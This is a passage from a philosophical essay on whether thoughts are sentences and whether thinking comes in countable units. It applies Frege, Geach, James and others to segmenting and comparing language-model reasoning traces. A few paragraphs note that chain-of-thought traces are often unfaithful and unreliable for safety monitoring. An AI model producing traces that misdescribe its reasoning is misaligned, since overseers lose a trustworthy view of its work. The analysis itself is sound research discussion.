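Even if Dummett is right, his conclusion is about the order of explanation. He would explain the thought that Bob loves Mary through the meaning of a sentence, and other sentences may have the same meaning. *What would it mean for natural language to be the language of thought?* (Dupre, 2020) also separates Davidson's and Dummett's views from the claim that thoughts are sentences.

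Wilfrid Sellars gave a different account of how thought depends on language. In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), he imagines people who can talk about public objects and behaviour but have no idea of inner thoughts. One of them, Jones, wonders why the others act intelligently even when silent. He suggests that something goes on inside them that has meaning, as speech does, but involves no sound and no hidden tongue. He then teaches them to describe themselves using this theory, until they can report their own thoughts without observing their own behaviour.

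The argument is that our idea of thought is an explanatory theory modelled on speech, so we understand a thought's content by comparing it to what a sentence does. But a model doesn't share all its features with the thing it explains. Physicists once modelled gas molecules on tiny bouncing balls without supposing that molecules have the colour of the balls. Word order could likewise be a feature of the model that thoughts lack.

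Andrew Woodfield used the idea of a model against Tyler Burge, who had argued that what a person thinks depends partly on their community. Woodfield accepts that we specify thoughts by analogy with the sentences of a public language. But he says that thoughts are inner states that have content whether or not anyone describes them, and that their identity doesn't depend on the sentences. He therefore holds claim (a) without claim (c). He then has to explain what gives an inner state its content, since the model sentence no longer does.

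### Whether thoughts are sentences

Dupre examines the most direct version of (c), which he calls the Identification Hypothesis. The hypothesis is that thoughts that have a complete content and can combine with others in reasoning, such as beliefs, are identical to expressions of natural language. He treats this as a scientific hypothesis, like the claim that lightning is an electrical discharge.

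Some of the evidence comes from sentences that seem not to express any thought. In this set, which Dupre takes from John Collins, the asterisk marks a sentence that breaks the rules of grammar:

- Anton broke the bed.
- The bed broke.
- Anton made the bed.
- \*The bed made.

The argument runs as follows:

1. "The bed broke" expresses a complete thought, and "\*The bed made" doesn't.
2. Nothing about breaking and making explains this, since a bed needs an outside cause for either.
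3. Grammar does explain it. The verb "break" can do without a mention of who did the breaking, but "make" requires a maker, so "the bed" would have to be both the maker and the thing made.
4. So the limits of grammar are also limits on thought, as we would expect if thoughts were sentences.

But we can easily have the thought that someone or other made a bed, and "The bed got made" expresses it. The problem is with one string of words, which doesn't settle whether somebody made the bed or the bed made itself. Dupre points out that we have no such trouble with "The child seems sleeping", which is also ungrammatical. This shows that some grammatical faults damage understanding more than others, which is a much weaker claim than (c).

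An older objection to the hypothesis is that one sentence can express two thoughts. "Bob is dumb", an example from the essay *Do We Think in Words?*, can mean that he is unintelligent or that he can't speak. If having the thought were just having the sentence in mind, these would be the same thought. Dupre replies that linguists explain this kind of ambiguity by positing two words that sound alike. When a whole phrase is ambiguous, as in "She put the keys in the basket on the floor", they assign it two underlying structures. On this version of the hypothesis, a thought is a structure that the speaker's internal language system builds, and the sounds or letters only express it.

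Dupre gives the same reply to a puzzle from the philosopher Saul Kripke. A man has heard of Paderewski the pianist and Paderewski the politician but doesn't know they are the same person. He seems to have two different thoughts that he would put in the same words. Dupre says the man has two names that happen to sound alike. But the names are spelled the same and refer to the same person, so an outsider could discover that there are two only by finding out what the man believes. We would then have to tell his thoughts apart before we could use his words to do so.

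Ambiguity is a limited objection because it shows only that the same words can express different thoughts. Translation suggests that different words can also express the same thought, as "I'm hungry" and "Tengo hambre" seem to. The defender replies that all human languages share one underlying system and differ only in vocabulary and in how speakers pronounce its structures. For example, English puts "what" at the front of "What did Harry buy?" and Mandarin leaves it after the verb, but on this account the two questions have the same underlying structure.

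Dupre calls this the best case for the hypothesis but says it is highly controversial, since most linguists still think that languages differ in their grammar too. If they are right, and speakers of different languages have the same thoughts, then a thought can't be identical to a sentence of either language. It could still be true that every thought occurs in some sentence, but that different sentences can carry the same thought. This weaker hypothesis leaves out the part of (c) that matters for paraphrase.

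Dupre adds an objection of his own, from sentences that people understand although the grammar shouldn't allow them:

1. People understand "Ivan sneezed his tooth across the table" and "Siobhan danced the night away".
2. On standard assumptions, the internal grammar can't build these sentences, because "sneeze" and "dance" don't take objects of this kind.
3. So people can have thoughts that are not sentences of their language.

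One answer is that such sentences are unusual pronunciations of regular ones, so that "danced the night away" has the structure of "danced until the night was over". Another is that listeners understand a faulty sentence by repairing it into a regular one. Both answers risk allowing sentences that English speakers reject, because a rule that made sense of "danced the night away" should do the same for "\*Siobhan danced happily the night away".

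Dupre finds a harder case in "This is the department which employs a teacher who speaks every language." This can mean that one teacher speaks every language, or that for every language some teacher in the department speaks it. The second reading would require moving "every language" out of the clause that begins with "who", which the grammar normally doesn't allow. Dupre admits that this reading is a little unnatural, so he doesn't rely much on the example. He ends with a qualified defence of the hypothesis and leaves the question to future work in linguistics.

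The more these defences succeed, the less the visible wording matters. For example, on the usual analysis, "She loved him, and he her" and "She loved him, and he loved her" are one expression that speakers can pronounce in two ways, so the hypothesis would count them as one thought.

### Thoughts that come into being as we speak

Frankfort (2024), in *Inner speech and the nature of conscious thought*, defends a view that is easy to mistake for (c). He argues that some thinking consists in speaking, either aloud or silently, and that the act of speaking helps to determine what the thought is. His argument starts from the theory of speech acts, which separates what an utterance is about (its content) from what the speaker does with it (its force), such as asserting, asking or ordering:

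1. A speech act has both a content and a force.
2. The two come together only when the speaker produces a sentence.
3. Combining them is part of producing the sentence, which is part of performing the speech act.
4. When we say what someone was thinking, we include the force.
5. So the complete thought can't have been in the person's head before he or she spoke.

On the standard theory, "Go to the store, John!", "Will John go to the store?" and "John will go to the store" all have the same content, namely John's going to the store. Yet we wouldn't say that the three speakers were thinking the same thing, since one wanted him to go, another wondered whether he would and the third predicted that he would. Frankfort holds that the same is true when people say such things silently to themselves.

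Frankfort's weakest step is his claim that content and force come together only in a sentence. Someone can apparently wonder whether John will go, or want him to, before finding any words, and wondering already differs from wanting much as a question differs from an order. Frankfort accepts that before people speak they have information about John and the store and an intention to do something with it, such as ask a question, but he denies that this is yet a determinate thought. This denial depends on the further claim that only language can join the two, which anyone who believes in wordless thinking will reject. He accepts that not all thinking involves language and limits his thesis to the kind that does.

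Another difficulty is that people sometimes have to search for words, which *Do We Think in Words?* treats as evidence that the thought comes first. Frankfort can answer that something comes first but is still unfinished. The experience of searching fits both descriptions, since the thought might be finished before the search or during it.

Unlike defenders of (c), Frankfort doesn't identify a thought with a sentence. He accepts that content distinguishes one thought from another, and he notes that the same silent sentence can express different thoughts depending on its context and force. He argues that a thought isn't complete until the speaker produces some sentence, but he doesn't show that a paraphrase with the same content and force would have produced a different thought.

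### Frege's test for the same thought

For Frege, a thought is the sense of a sentence. It is true or false, and many people can grasp the same one. He described sentences as the clothing of thoughts, and Preston explains that in Frege's view our minds can't grasp a thought until language clothes it. That puts Frege close to (a), but he rejected (c), because he held that different sentences can express the same thought. In an unpublished piece of 1897, he wrote that "M gave document A to N", "Document A was given to N by M" and "N received document A from M" all do so. He also held that tone makes no difference to the thought, so calling a dog a "cur" adds contempt but nothing that could be true or false.

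In a 1906 survey of his logical doctrines, he proposed that two sentences express the same thought if anyone who accepts one as true must at once accept the other, and vice versa, provided that neither is hard to understand. His three sentences about the document pass this test. The report that the bank president is at home and the report that the dog's master is at home fail it, because the customer accepts only one of them.

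The test is less helpful when people need time to see that two sentences are equivalent. "There are 7,387 pencils" and "There are 83 × 89 pencils" must both be true or both be false, but most people would have to do the multiplication before they accepted both, so these are two thoughts by the test. "There are 96 pencils" and "There are 12 × 8 pencils" are one thought for an adult who knows the tables and two for a young child. If thoughts are contents that everyone can share, the number of thoughts shouldn't depend on a person's skill at arithmetic.

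A longer series of equivalent sentences creates a logical problem. If A is the same thought as B, and B is the same thought as C, then A must be the same thought as C. But someone who sees at once that A is equivalent to B, and B to C, may not see at once that A is equivalent to C. Suppose we repeatedly add "It is false that it is false that" to the front of "66 pencils are left". Each sentence is obviously equivalent to the one before, but after twenty rounds nobody could match the last sentence to the original without counting. Frege's proviso excludes the last sentence as hard to understand, but then the test gives no answer in just the cases where one might want it.

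In a letter to Husserl in the same year, Frege proposed that two sentences express the same thought if logic alone rules out that one is true and the other false, setting aside sentences with logically self-evident parts. This criterion doesn't depend on what anyone accepts at once, and it handles a long series without trouble, but it counts too many sentences as expressing the same thought. Frege believed that arithmetic is part of logic, so a sentence about 7,387 pencils would express the same thought as the same sentence about 83 × 89 pencils, although someone can believe one and doubt the other. He had introduced senses largely to explain how sentences about the same thing can differ in the information they convey, and under this criterion senses explain only some of those differences.

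### Active and passive

The clearest argument against (c) uses a change of syntax. In *Do We Think in Words?* it goes roughly like this:

1. What someone thinks in thinking that Bob loves Mary is exactly what they think in thinking that Mary is loved by Bob.
2. "Bob loves Mary" and "Mary is loved by Bob" are different sentences.
3. If thoughts were English sentences, accepting one sentence would give a person a different belief from accepting the other.
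4. So thoughts are not English sentences.

A defender of (c) will reject the first premise. They can say there are two thoughts, so closely linked that nobody who has one would reject the other. Frege's test can't settle this, since it counts thoughts linked that closely as the same thought. But the defender then has to find a difference between the thoughts besides the wording. The sentences are true in the same situations, the same evidence supports both, and either belief would explain the same behaviour. The best candidate is emphasis, since the active sentence more naturally answers a question about Bob, and the passive a question about Mary. Frege would treat emphasis as a feature of the sentence, not the thought.

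The argument needs only one pair of sentences, and it doesn't show that changing active to passive always keeps the thought. "Every pupil has read a book" is true even if each pupil read a different book, while "A book has been read by every pupil" suggests that they all read the same one. Wording C of the pencil solution has a similar ambiguity. Alone, "8 were held by each of 12 boxes" could mean that there are eight pencils in total and every box holds all of them. The grammar allows this reading, but readers rule it out because a pencil can't be in two boxes at once.

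### Quine's complaint about propositions

When we say that two sentences express the same thought, we seem to assume that there is a third thing, a proposition, which both of them express. Preston describes how Bertrand Russell made propositions central to the theory of mind by treating belief, hope and fear as different relations that a person can have to one. The American philosopher W. V. Quine thought that philosophers had no right to such objects, for the following reasons:

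1. We shouldn't accept things of some kind unless we can say when we have one of them and when we have two. Quine's slogan was "no entity without identity".
2. Two sentences express the same proposition if they have the same meaning.
3. We have no clear account of when sentences have the same meaning. The usual explanations rely on ideas such as necessity or truth by definition, which are no clearer. And two ways of translating a foreign language could fit everything its speakers do and still disagree about what a sentence means.
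4. So we shouldn't accept propositions.

Paul Grice and Peter Strawson replied in 1956 to an earlier version of the complaint about meaning. They argued that if people largely agree when they apply a distinction to new cases, without having learned a list, then they are drawing some distinction. People do this with "means the same". Quine's demand for a criterion is also stricter than what we ask elsewhere, since we accept that mountains exist without a rule for whether a ridge with two peaks is one mountain or two. Neither reply defines sameness of meaning, and the argument about translation needs a separate answer.

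Quine sometimes suggested treating a belief as a relation to a sentence instead of a proposition. Anyone can check whether two sentences are the same by seeing whether they contain the same words in the same order. But the belief that Bob loves Mary and the belief that Mary is loved by Bob would then have different objects, although in practice everyone treats them as the same belief. The proposal is also a decision about how to describe beliefs, and it doesn't show that people think in sentences. Quine's complaint that propositions lack a clear test for sameness is a reason to doubt that there is always a definite answer to whether two thoughts are the same, but it doesn't show that every rewording is a new thought.

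### Two pairs of sentences

The table shows how these views apply to the sentences about Bob and Mary and to those about 7,387 and 83 × 89 pencils. Most of the answers are inferences, and they are least certain for Davidson, Dummett and Sellars, whose arguments were mainly about other questions.

| View | Relation to claims (a) to (c) | "Bob loves Mary" and "Mary is loved by Bob" | "7,387 pencils" and "83 × 89 pencils" |
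|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Defends (b) | One thought, if either sentence reports the belief equally well | Two, since a person can believe one and doubt the other |
| Dummett | Explains thought through language | One, if the sentences have the same meaning | Two, if they differ in meaning |
| Sellars | Models thought on speech, close to (a) | One, if both do the same work in reasoning | Probably two |
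| Identification Hypothesis, strict version | Is a form of (c) | Two, if the passive has its own underlying structure | Two |
| Identification Hypothesis, weaker version | Every thought occurs in some sentence | Possibly one | Probably two |
| Frankfort | Speaking partly makes some thoughts | One, if content and force are the same | Two, if the contents differ |
| Frege, acceptance at once | Rejects (c) | One | Two for most people |
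| Frege, letter to Husserl | Rejects (c) | One | One |
| Quine | Doubts that there are shared contents | Two sentences, and perhaps no further fact | Two sentences, and perhaps no further fact |

The active and the passive could count as two thoughts because of their form alone only under the strict Identification Hypothesis, and only if their underlying structures differ. Many linguists think they do, but a reader can't tell by comparing the words on the page. The views divide differently over the pencil sentences, because it is unclear whether those have the same content.

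## Does thinking come in separate, countable thoughts?

Asking whether two sentences express one thought or two assumes that we can count thoughts. That seems reasonable for the contents of thinking, but the activity of thinking through a problem less obviously divides into separate thoughts. If it doesn't, a program that cuts a reasoning trace into steps can't be finding divisions that were already in the thinking. Whether thinking divides this way is a different question from how closely thoughts depend on words, because wordless thinking might also come in separate units.

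### Geach's argument for separate thoughts

The British philosopher Peter Geach argued for separate thoughts in "What Do We Think With?", an essay reprinted in his book *God and the Soul* (1969). The philosopher Elijah Chudnoff quotes the main claims in The Brains Blog's *Cognitive Phenomenology*. Thinking, according to Geach, consists in having a series of thoughts, and:

- we can count them off as the first, the second, the third and so on;
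- if a thought is complex, all its elements are present at once;
- no thought passes gradually into the next.

The reasoning depends on what it is to judge that something is so. As Chudnoff explains it, Geach has in mind mental states that consist only of an attitude, such as believing, and a content. A person either has that attitude to that content or doesn't. Applied to the pencils, the argument runs roughly as follows:

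1. To judge that 66 pencils are left is to accept that whole content as true.
2. Someone who has got only as far as "66 pencils" hasn't yet judged anything.
3. So a judgement doesn't arrive piece by piece, as a spoken sentence does.
4. So one judgement can't turn gradually into another.

The move from 3 to 4 needs support, which Matthew Soteriou gives in *The Mind's Construction* (2013). Suppose someone says, in a muddle, "There were 96 pencils were sold." The words "96 pencils" end one clause and begin another, so the clauses overlap in time. Two judgements about the 96 pencils also share part of their content. But Soteriou argues that this doesn't let them overlap in time, because the parts of a judgement's content don't come one after another, so the first judgement has no last part that could also be the first part of the second.

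The argument works better for the content than for the attitude. A pupil can't half-judge that 66 pencils are left by thinking only of the pencils, but she can gradually become surer that 66 is right. If her confidence rises slowly while she checks the sum, it isn't clear when she made the judgement, or whether she made one or several.

### James's stream

The American psychologist William James had taken the opposite view in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). He thought "chain" and "train" were poor words for consciousness because it is not made of joined pieces, and he proposed "stream" instead. James says that a clap of thunder does not cut the stream in two, and that thinking it does confuses the thought with the thing it is about. The silence stops when the thunder starts, but the experience of the thunder includes a sense that the silence has just ended. He compares the change from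 one thought to another to a joint in bamboo, which is not a break in the wood.

James's main example is the thought that the pack of cards is on the table. Saying this takes time, and he holds that the thought lasts throughout. Before the speaker starts talking, the whole thought is present as an intention to say it. During the sentence, the cards are the most prominent part of the thought at one moment and the table at another. After the last word, the speaker grasps the whole again, more fully than before. Every slice of this time, however thin, contains a thought of the whole content, though no two slices are quite alike.

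Geach attacked this example, but he and James agree that the speaker does not have an idea of the cards and then an idea of the table, which together add up to the thought. They disagree about whether anything changes while the thought lasts. James says that the emphasis moves from word to word, and Geach says that there is no succession within a thought.

James also argues that people mistakenly believe in separate thoughts because they name their thoughts after the things they are about, and those things are separate. Looking inward doesn't correct the mistake, because someone who stops in the middle of a thought to examine it usually catches only the last word. James compares psychologists who recognise only definite images with someone who says that a river consists of pailfuls and barrelfuls of water.

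James accepts that the stream of thought has a rhythm, alternating like a bird between flights and perchings. At the perchings we hold something steady in mind, often a conclusion, and in the flights we pass from one perching to the next. He says that language follows this rhythm by closing every sentence with a full stop.

One of his arguments for continuity is that no change in the brain is completely abrupt, so no change in the mind can be either. In reply to a reader, Chudnoff gives a reason to doubt this argument. A continuous process in the brain might still produce a discrete series of mental states, for example if a new state occurred each time some quantity crossed a threshold. Separate events in the brain could also sustain a single lasting mental state.

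### Whether a judgement takes time

On Geach's view, a judgement doesn't unfold in stages, so we can't say how long it takes. In a passage that the blog Futility Closet (2021) reprints, he accepts that a mental image can stay in someone's mind for as long as a beetle takes to crawl across a table, but he thinks it makes no sense to say that someone "was thinking" a given thought for that long. He adds that this doesn't make every thought instantaneous. His point seems to be that questions about length don't apply to thoughts, much as they don't apply to promises, even though saying "I promise" takes a second or two.

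Gaultier defends this view in *On the Processuality of Thought* by distinguishing judging something from thinking about it. Thinking about a problem is an activity that a person can time, interrupt and resume. The judgements they make along the way are not activities and have no duration. A person can therefore spend half an hour working out what follows, even though the individual inferences they draw take no time.

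Gaultier also follows Geach in holding that we can't match a judgement with an exact moment. On this view, a thought may have occurred to someone at breakfast, but not at exactly 8:14 and 20 seconds. This claim is stronger than the claim that a judgement has no duration, and doesn't follow from it. Winning a race has no duration either, since a runner is either still running or has won, yet a camera at the finishing line can show when it happened. Geach needed the stronger claim to argue that thinking isn't a physical activity, as Dillard explains in *Out of the Ordinary* (2024). Someone can accept that thoughts are countable without accepting that they can't be timed.

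The point about usage is also questionable, since people do say things like "All morning I was thinking that I should call her." Geach could answer that the same thought kept coming back, but then we should be able to ask how many times, and usually nobody could say.

### Separate thoughts within a stream

Chudnoff argues that Geach's claims are compatible with a stream of consciousness. He was answering philosophers who use Geach to deny that thinking has a conscious feel of its own. He defines a stream by three conditions:

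- experiences at the same time tend to belong together;
- the experiences at any two times differ in some way;
- experiences at nearby times tend to belong together as well.

None of this rules out separate thoughts. Two experiences that share no part, such as a sight and a taste during a meal, can still belong together as parts of one larger experience. Chudnoff compares thoughts to the whole numbers, which are separate from one another but lie on a continuous number line. To refute James, Geach would have to show that thoughts interrupt the stream of consciousness, and Chudnoff sees no good reason to believe they do.

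This succeeds partly because Chudnoff defines a stream less strictly than James did. James says that successive states of mind shade gradually into each other. Geach denies this of thoughts, but thoughts as he describes them still fit Chudnoff's definition.

### Logging a model's thoughts

Philosophers who write about language models have mostly asked whether models have thoughts at all, but their proposals depend on how we count them. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, sets researchers the task of "thought logging". A thought logger would take a full description of a system's computation and list its attitudes to propositions over time, including its goals and its judgements. His own example is a chess move. For the pencils, a log might contain:

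- Goal: find how many pencils are left.
- Judgement (0.98 sure): there were 96 pencils.
- Judgement (0.95 sure): 66 pencils are left.

A complete log may be impossible, because anyone who believes that there were 96 pencils arguably also believes that there were 96 pencils or it is raining, and so on without end. Chalmers suggests recording only attitudes that are active at the time, or only the most significant ones, but ranking by significance would make the length of the log depend on what its users care about. Someone also has to choose the level of confidence at which the log gets a new entry, for example when a model's confidence in 66 climbs from 0.5 to 0.95 over twenty tokens. The log could still be useful if James is right, just as hourly temperature readings are useful although temperature changes continuously.

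Chalmers describes a chain of thought as, in a sense, "pre-interpreted". A sentence in it already states a whole proposition, and may also show whether that proposition is a goal or a judgement. In the best case, the chain of thought could serve as a kind of thought log. Researchers who study a model's internal activity have to work out what each pattern stands for, and some methods identify only single concepts. Knowing that the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active doesn't show whether the model represents "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans".

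He sets three limits on this. Traces are often unfaithful, meaning that they misdescribe the process that produced the answer. They are probably very incomplete. And they can play this role only for systems that use a chain of thought in their reasoning. If we ask another kind of system to write one, the text plays no part in how that system works, so we have even less reason to trust the text.

Even a faithful trace would not come already divided into log entries. Wordings A and B of the pencil solution have different numbers of sentences, but a log of either should contain the same two judgements, that there were 96 pencils and that 66 are left.

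### The comparison with inner speech

Buckner suggests in *The Talking of the Bot with Itself* that a language model is more like a person's inner speech than like a whole mind. On its own, a model lacks things like lasting personal memories and stable goals, but its words can direct and coordinate other components, as silent self-talk helps a child remember how to tie a shoe. Like inner speech, it is also serial and fairly slow, because it writes one token at a time.

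If the comparison is right, whether we can count thoughts by counting sentences depends on what inner speech is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inner Speech* (2023) describes three compatible views: inner speech expresses thoughts, it helps us to have them, or it sometimes is thought. Counting sentences would count thoughts only if inner speech is thought, and even then the count could be too high, because people repeat themselves. Someone subtracting 30 from 96 may keep repeating "ninety-six" to hold it in memory, without making a new judgement each time.

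Thinking also seems to happen without inner speech. Buckner cites research on people who report little or no inner speech. They did worse at judging rhymes and remembering words, but not clearly worse at switching between tasks. He concludes that inner speech is one strategy among several.

The text of a trace can be only loosely tied to the number of thoughts. Tree of Thoughts, a system from 2023, explores several lines of reasoning and defines a "thought" as a coherent piece of text that serves as an intermediate step. One of its tasks is to combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Each operation counts as one thought, so every solution has three. The system solved 74% of these puzzles, while GPT-4 without it solved 7.3%. The division was useful, but the designers chose it to fit the puzzle rather than discovering it in the model.

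In the other experiment, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained models to write meaningless filler, such as rows of dots, before answering. Models that failed two artificial tasks without filler got 94 to 100% right with it, apparently because the extra tokens allowed more computation. The dots don't show how many intermediate results the model reached.

### Whether to call the tokens thoughts

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should stop calling chain-of-thought tokens thoughts or reasoning. They prefer "derivational trace", which doesn't imply thinking. They object, for example, to the "aha moment" that DeepSeek reported in R1. Something has usually just changed in the mind of a person who says "aha", but when a model writes it, the only difference at the next token is that the text now includes that word.

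That is a good reason not to treat "aha" as a sign of sudden insight, but it doesn't rule out an earlier change. The computation that made "aha" likely may also have made a new approach likely, and causal tests on sentences suggest that some passages redirect a model's later work.

Experiments by Kambhampati and colleagues are a stronger argument. They trained models on mazes, giving each model the maze, the record of a standard search program solving it, and the path the program found. In some training sets, they replaced each record with one from a different maze. Models trained entirely on these mismatched records solved mazes about as well as models trained on correct ones, and sometimes better. Accuracy fell only when the training data mixed the two kinds. They suggest that a consistent pattern in the records helped the models more than the records' meaning did.

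These models learned from formal search records, so the result may not carry over to large models that write in English. It shows only that a trace can help a model without making sense. Kambhampati and colleagues also limit their claim to whether users can interpret the tokens, and they leave open how the tokens help the model. *Beyond Semantics* (2025), a companion paper, concludes that it is unwise to rely on these tokens for safety monitoring in critical uses until there is more than circumstantial evidence that they correspond to internal computations.

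Changing the name wouldn't settle whether a model has separate thoughts. The model could go through a countable series of internal states that doesn't match its text, or it could write sensible sentences without any such series.

### What each view means for cutting a trace

If Geach is right, and if models make judgements at all, then there is a correct number of judgements behind a trace, and a segmenter can get it wrong. Cutting wording B at its full stop gives one step, although B seems to express at least two judgements. Geach's view doesn't tell us where to cut, though, because he denies that a judgement lines up with any stretch of physical events. We shouldn't expect the judgement that there were 96 pencils to begin at one token and end at another. We would therefore have to check a segmenter against a list of judgements rather than boundaries between steps.

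If James is right, a chain of thought has no correct number of steps. Two segmenters that divide it differently may both be right for their purposes. Some cuts would still be better than others. A cut after "So there are 96" comes at a resting place, where the model has reached a result it can use, whereas a cut between "8 pencils" and "each" falls in the middle of a flight. James would also expect a step to lose some of its meaning when read alone, because part of that meaning lies in its relation to what came before.

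### Why writing looks discrete either way

Models learned to write from human text, which has full stops whatever goes on in the writer's mind, so a trace full of short, complete sentences doesn't show that the model thinks in short, complete thoughts. Geach and James would both expect sentences, Geach because he thought they report separate judgements and James because he thought they mark the resting places in a continuous stream of thought.

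Bayes' rule shows how little the sentences can tell us:

new odds = old odds × *P*(tidy sentences | separate thoughts) / *P*(tidy sentences | continuous thinking).

Suppose separate thoughts and continuous thinking start out equally likely, and we would see tidy sentences with probability 0.99 if thoughts are separate and 0.97 if thinking is continuous. Seeing tidy sentences then raises the probability of separate thoughts from 50% to about 50.5%.

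Untidy text is also weak evidence that the thinking behind it is continuous. When a reader of Chudnoff's post asked about a long unpunctuated passage from James Joyce's *Ulysses*, Chudnoff replied that the monologue might be continuous and still accompany a series of separate beliefs and wishes. Similarly, deleting the full stops from wording A wouldn't make the reasoning behind it more continuous.

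Counting the model's separate operations, one for each token, doesn't help either. If each were a thought, wording A would contain about 25 thoughts, including one for a full stop. Researchers could instead track how strongly the model's internal activity favours 66 as the model writes. A sudden jump would fit Geach's picture better than a slow climb, but a slow climb could still produce a separate judgement when it passed some threshold.

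## When do two differently worded passages count as the same step?

Detecting loops, comparing two traces and counting how often a model repeats itself all require recognising the same step in different words. There are usually too many passages to compare by hand, so researchers use automatic tests. They commonly measure how close two passages' embeddings are, check whether each passage implies the other, or ask a language model whether the two match.

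### Closeness of embeddings

We can picture an embedding as an arrow in a space with hundreds of dimensions. The usual way to compare two arrows *u* and *v* is by the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|),

where *u* · *v* is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, and |*u*| and |*v*| are their lengths. The cosine is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Researchers pick a threshold, such as 0.8, and treat two passages as the same if their cosine is higher.

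The test takes little compute because the embedding model processes each passage only once. But embeddings reflect topic and vocabulary as well as what a passage claims. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, took 1,000 correct answers to factual questions and changed only the key fact in each, a change like replacing "Paris" with "Madrid" in a sentence about the capital of France. The average cosine similarity between the original and altered answers was 0.91, even though they contradict each other.

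The same thing could easily happen with the pencils. The first sentence of wording A is "12 boxes hold 8 pencils each, so there are 96." A faulty copy that ends in 86 differs from it by one digit. The matching sentence in wording C, "There were 96, because 8 were held by each of 12 boxes", has the right number but a different order and a passive verb. An embedding model would probably place the faulty copy closer to the original than it places the rewording. If so, any threshold that counts the rewording as the same step also counts the faulty copy.

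### Entailment in both directions

The second test comes from work on measuring how sure a model is of its answers. If a model gives a different answer each time, it is probably guessing, but a mere change of wording shouldn't count as a different answer. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, give the example of a model that names the capital of France as "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. Entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, is

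*H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*,

which comes to 0.94 for the three answers. Adding together the two that mean Paris leaves probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy falls to 0.33. They call this second figure semantic entropy.

They count two answers as meaning the same, and add them together, if each entails the other, so that neither could be true while the other was false. One direction isn't enough, because "66 pencils are left" entails "Some pencils are left" but not the reverse. They put the question in front of each answer, since "Paris" alone isn't a claim. A small language model, trained to sort pairs of sentences into entailment, contradiction or neither, then checks both directions.

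On 300 hand-labelled samples from each of two sets of questions, the rule agreed with the labels about 93% and 95% of the time. When Kuhn and colleagues made the answers so random that many were nonsense, its accuracy on a sample of 100 fell to 61%. Hoche and colleagues found that entailment scores can be low even for correct answers. They paired correct answers of very different lengths, such as "It is Paris" and a full sentence, and the average score was 0.29, where a good test would give a score near 1. These results are compatible, because Hoche and colleagues picked pairs that differ a lot in length, and most samples from one model don't differ that much.

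Entailment in both directions can also be too strict about detail. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, asked a model when a television service was launched. Some answers gave the exact date and one gave only the year. The test put the year-only answer in a separate group, so the model looked unsure, although the year was probably all the question needed. Long passages make this worse because they contain more details that can differ. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) points out that strict entailment separates long texts that are almost the same. Wordings A and B of the pencil solution should pass because they contain the same facts. If A also mentioned that the shop should order more pencils, the two would fail.

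For mathematics, though, the rule taken literally is far too lenient. If we put the pencil problem before "There were 96 pencils" and before "66 pencils are left", each statement entails the other, because both follow from the numbers in the problem. The rule would then count the multiplication, the subtraction and every other correct deduction in the trace as the same step. Frege's criterion in his letter to Husserl has the same fault.

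In practice, a trained classifier probably wouldn't merge the two passages. It learned from people's judgements about ordinary sentences, and people tend to call something entailed only if they can see that it follows. So the test is useful for reasoning steps partly because the classifier is bad at arithmetic. A stronger model that worked out both numbers could reasonably answer "entailment" each time, which would leave fewer distinct steps in the trace.

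Hoche and colleagues propose instead that two passages match if they give the same answer to the same question. They trained an embedding model that reads the question along with the answer, using pairs of correct answers as matches and pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer as mismatches. When they put it into seven existing measures of uncertainty, it improved 120 of 126 results. Those results show how well the measures detect wrong answers to short questions, but a step in a trace doesn't come with a question. We could supply one, such as "How many pencils were there at first?" The sentences from A and C would then match, and the copy that ends in 86 wouldn't. But a passage that added 8 to itself until it reached 96 would also match, although many people would call that a different step.

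### A language model's verdict

The most direct test is to ask a capable model whether two passages are the same. Farquhar and colleagues graded answers this way, asking GPT-4 whether a proposed answer meant the same as the expected one in the context of the question. A good model can distinguish 86 from 96, and it can ignore a difference between a date and a year if the context makes it unimportant.

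The verdict depends on how we word the question. The sentences from A and C should count as the same if we ask whether they contain the same calculation, but not if we ask whether they present the reasoning in the same order, because A works towards the 96 and C starts from it. "Do these mean the same?" doesn't specify which comparison to make, so the model may not interpret it the same way every time.

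None of the tests is clearly the best. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared automatic groupings of answers with a human rater's. The methods included judging entailment with a general language model, judging it with a smaller model trained for the task, and grouping by embeddings. Their scores ranged from 0.60 to 0.89 on measures where 1 is perfect agreement, and each of the three scored highest on at least one measure. Some of the disagreement may come from the rater, since another person might have grouped the answers differently.

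### Why a threshold cannot define sameness

As with Frege's test, chains of matches cause a problem, because sameness is transitive and similarity isn't. If passage A is the same step as B, and B is the same step as C, then A and C must be the same step, even though they may not be similar.

Suppose three passages have embeddings in one plane at angles of 0°, 30° and 60°. The cosine is 0.87 between the first and second and between the second and third, but 0.5 between the first and third. With a threshold of 0.8, the first matches the second and the second matches the third, but the first doesn't match the third. A fourth passage at 90° would match the third and have a cosine of 0 with the first.

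Raising the cosine similarity threshold only makes the chain longer. A threshold of 0.8 allows an angle of about 37° between neighbouring passages, and 0.99 allows about 8°, but twelve links of 7.5° still add up to a right angle. Only a threshold of 1 removes the problem, and then the test no longer allows for rewording.

This affects how many steps we count. To save time, Kuhn and colleagues compare each new answer only with the first member of each existing group, which is safe if the relation is transitive. If we group the three arrows this way starting at 0°, the 30° arrow joins the first group and the 60° arrow starts a second. If we start at 30°, both of the others join it, leaving one group. In the same way, a set of passages can count as one step or two depending on which passage we start with.

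Two-way entailment is transitive in logic, but a model's judgements of it needn't be. Kuhn and colleagues admit that their test sometimes matches answers that aren't quite equivalent, so the groups could depend on the order in which answers are compared. They say this rarely matters because most of their cases are clear-cut. That is plausible for questions about capitals, where no answer falls between "Paris" and "London" in meaning. A long trace is more likely to contain intermediate cases, because a model may restate an idea ten times and change it a little each time.

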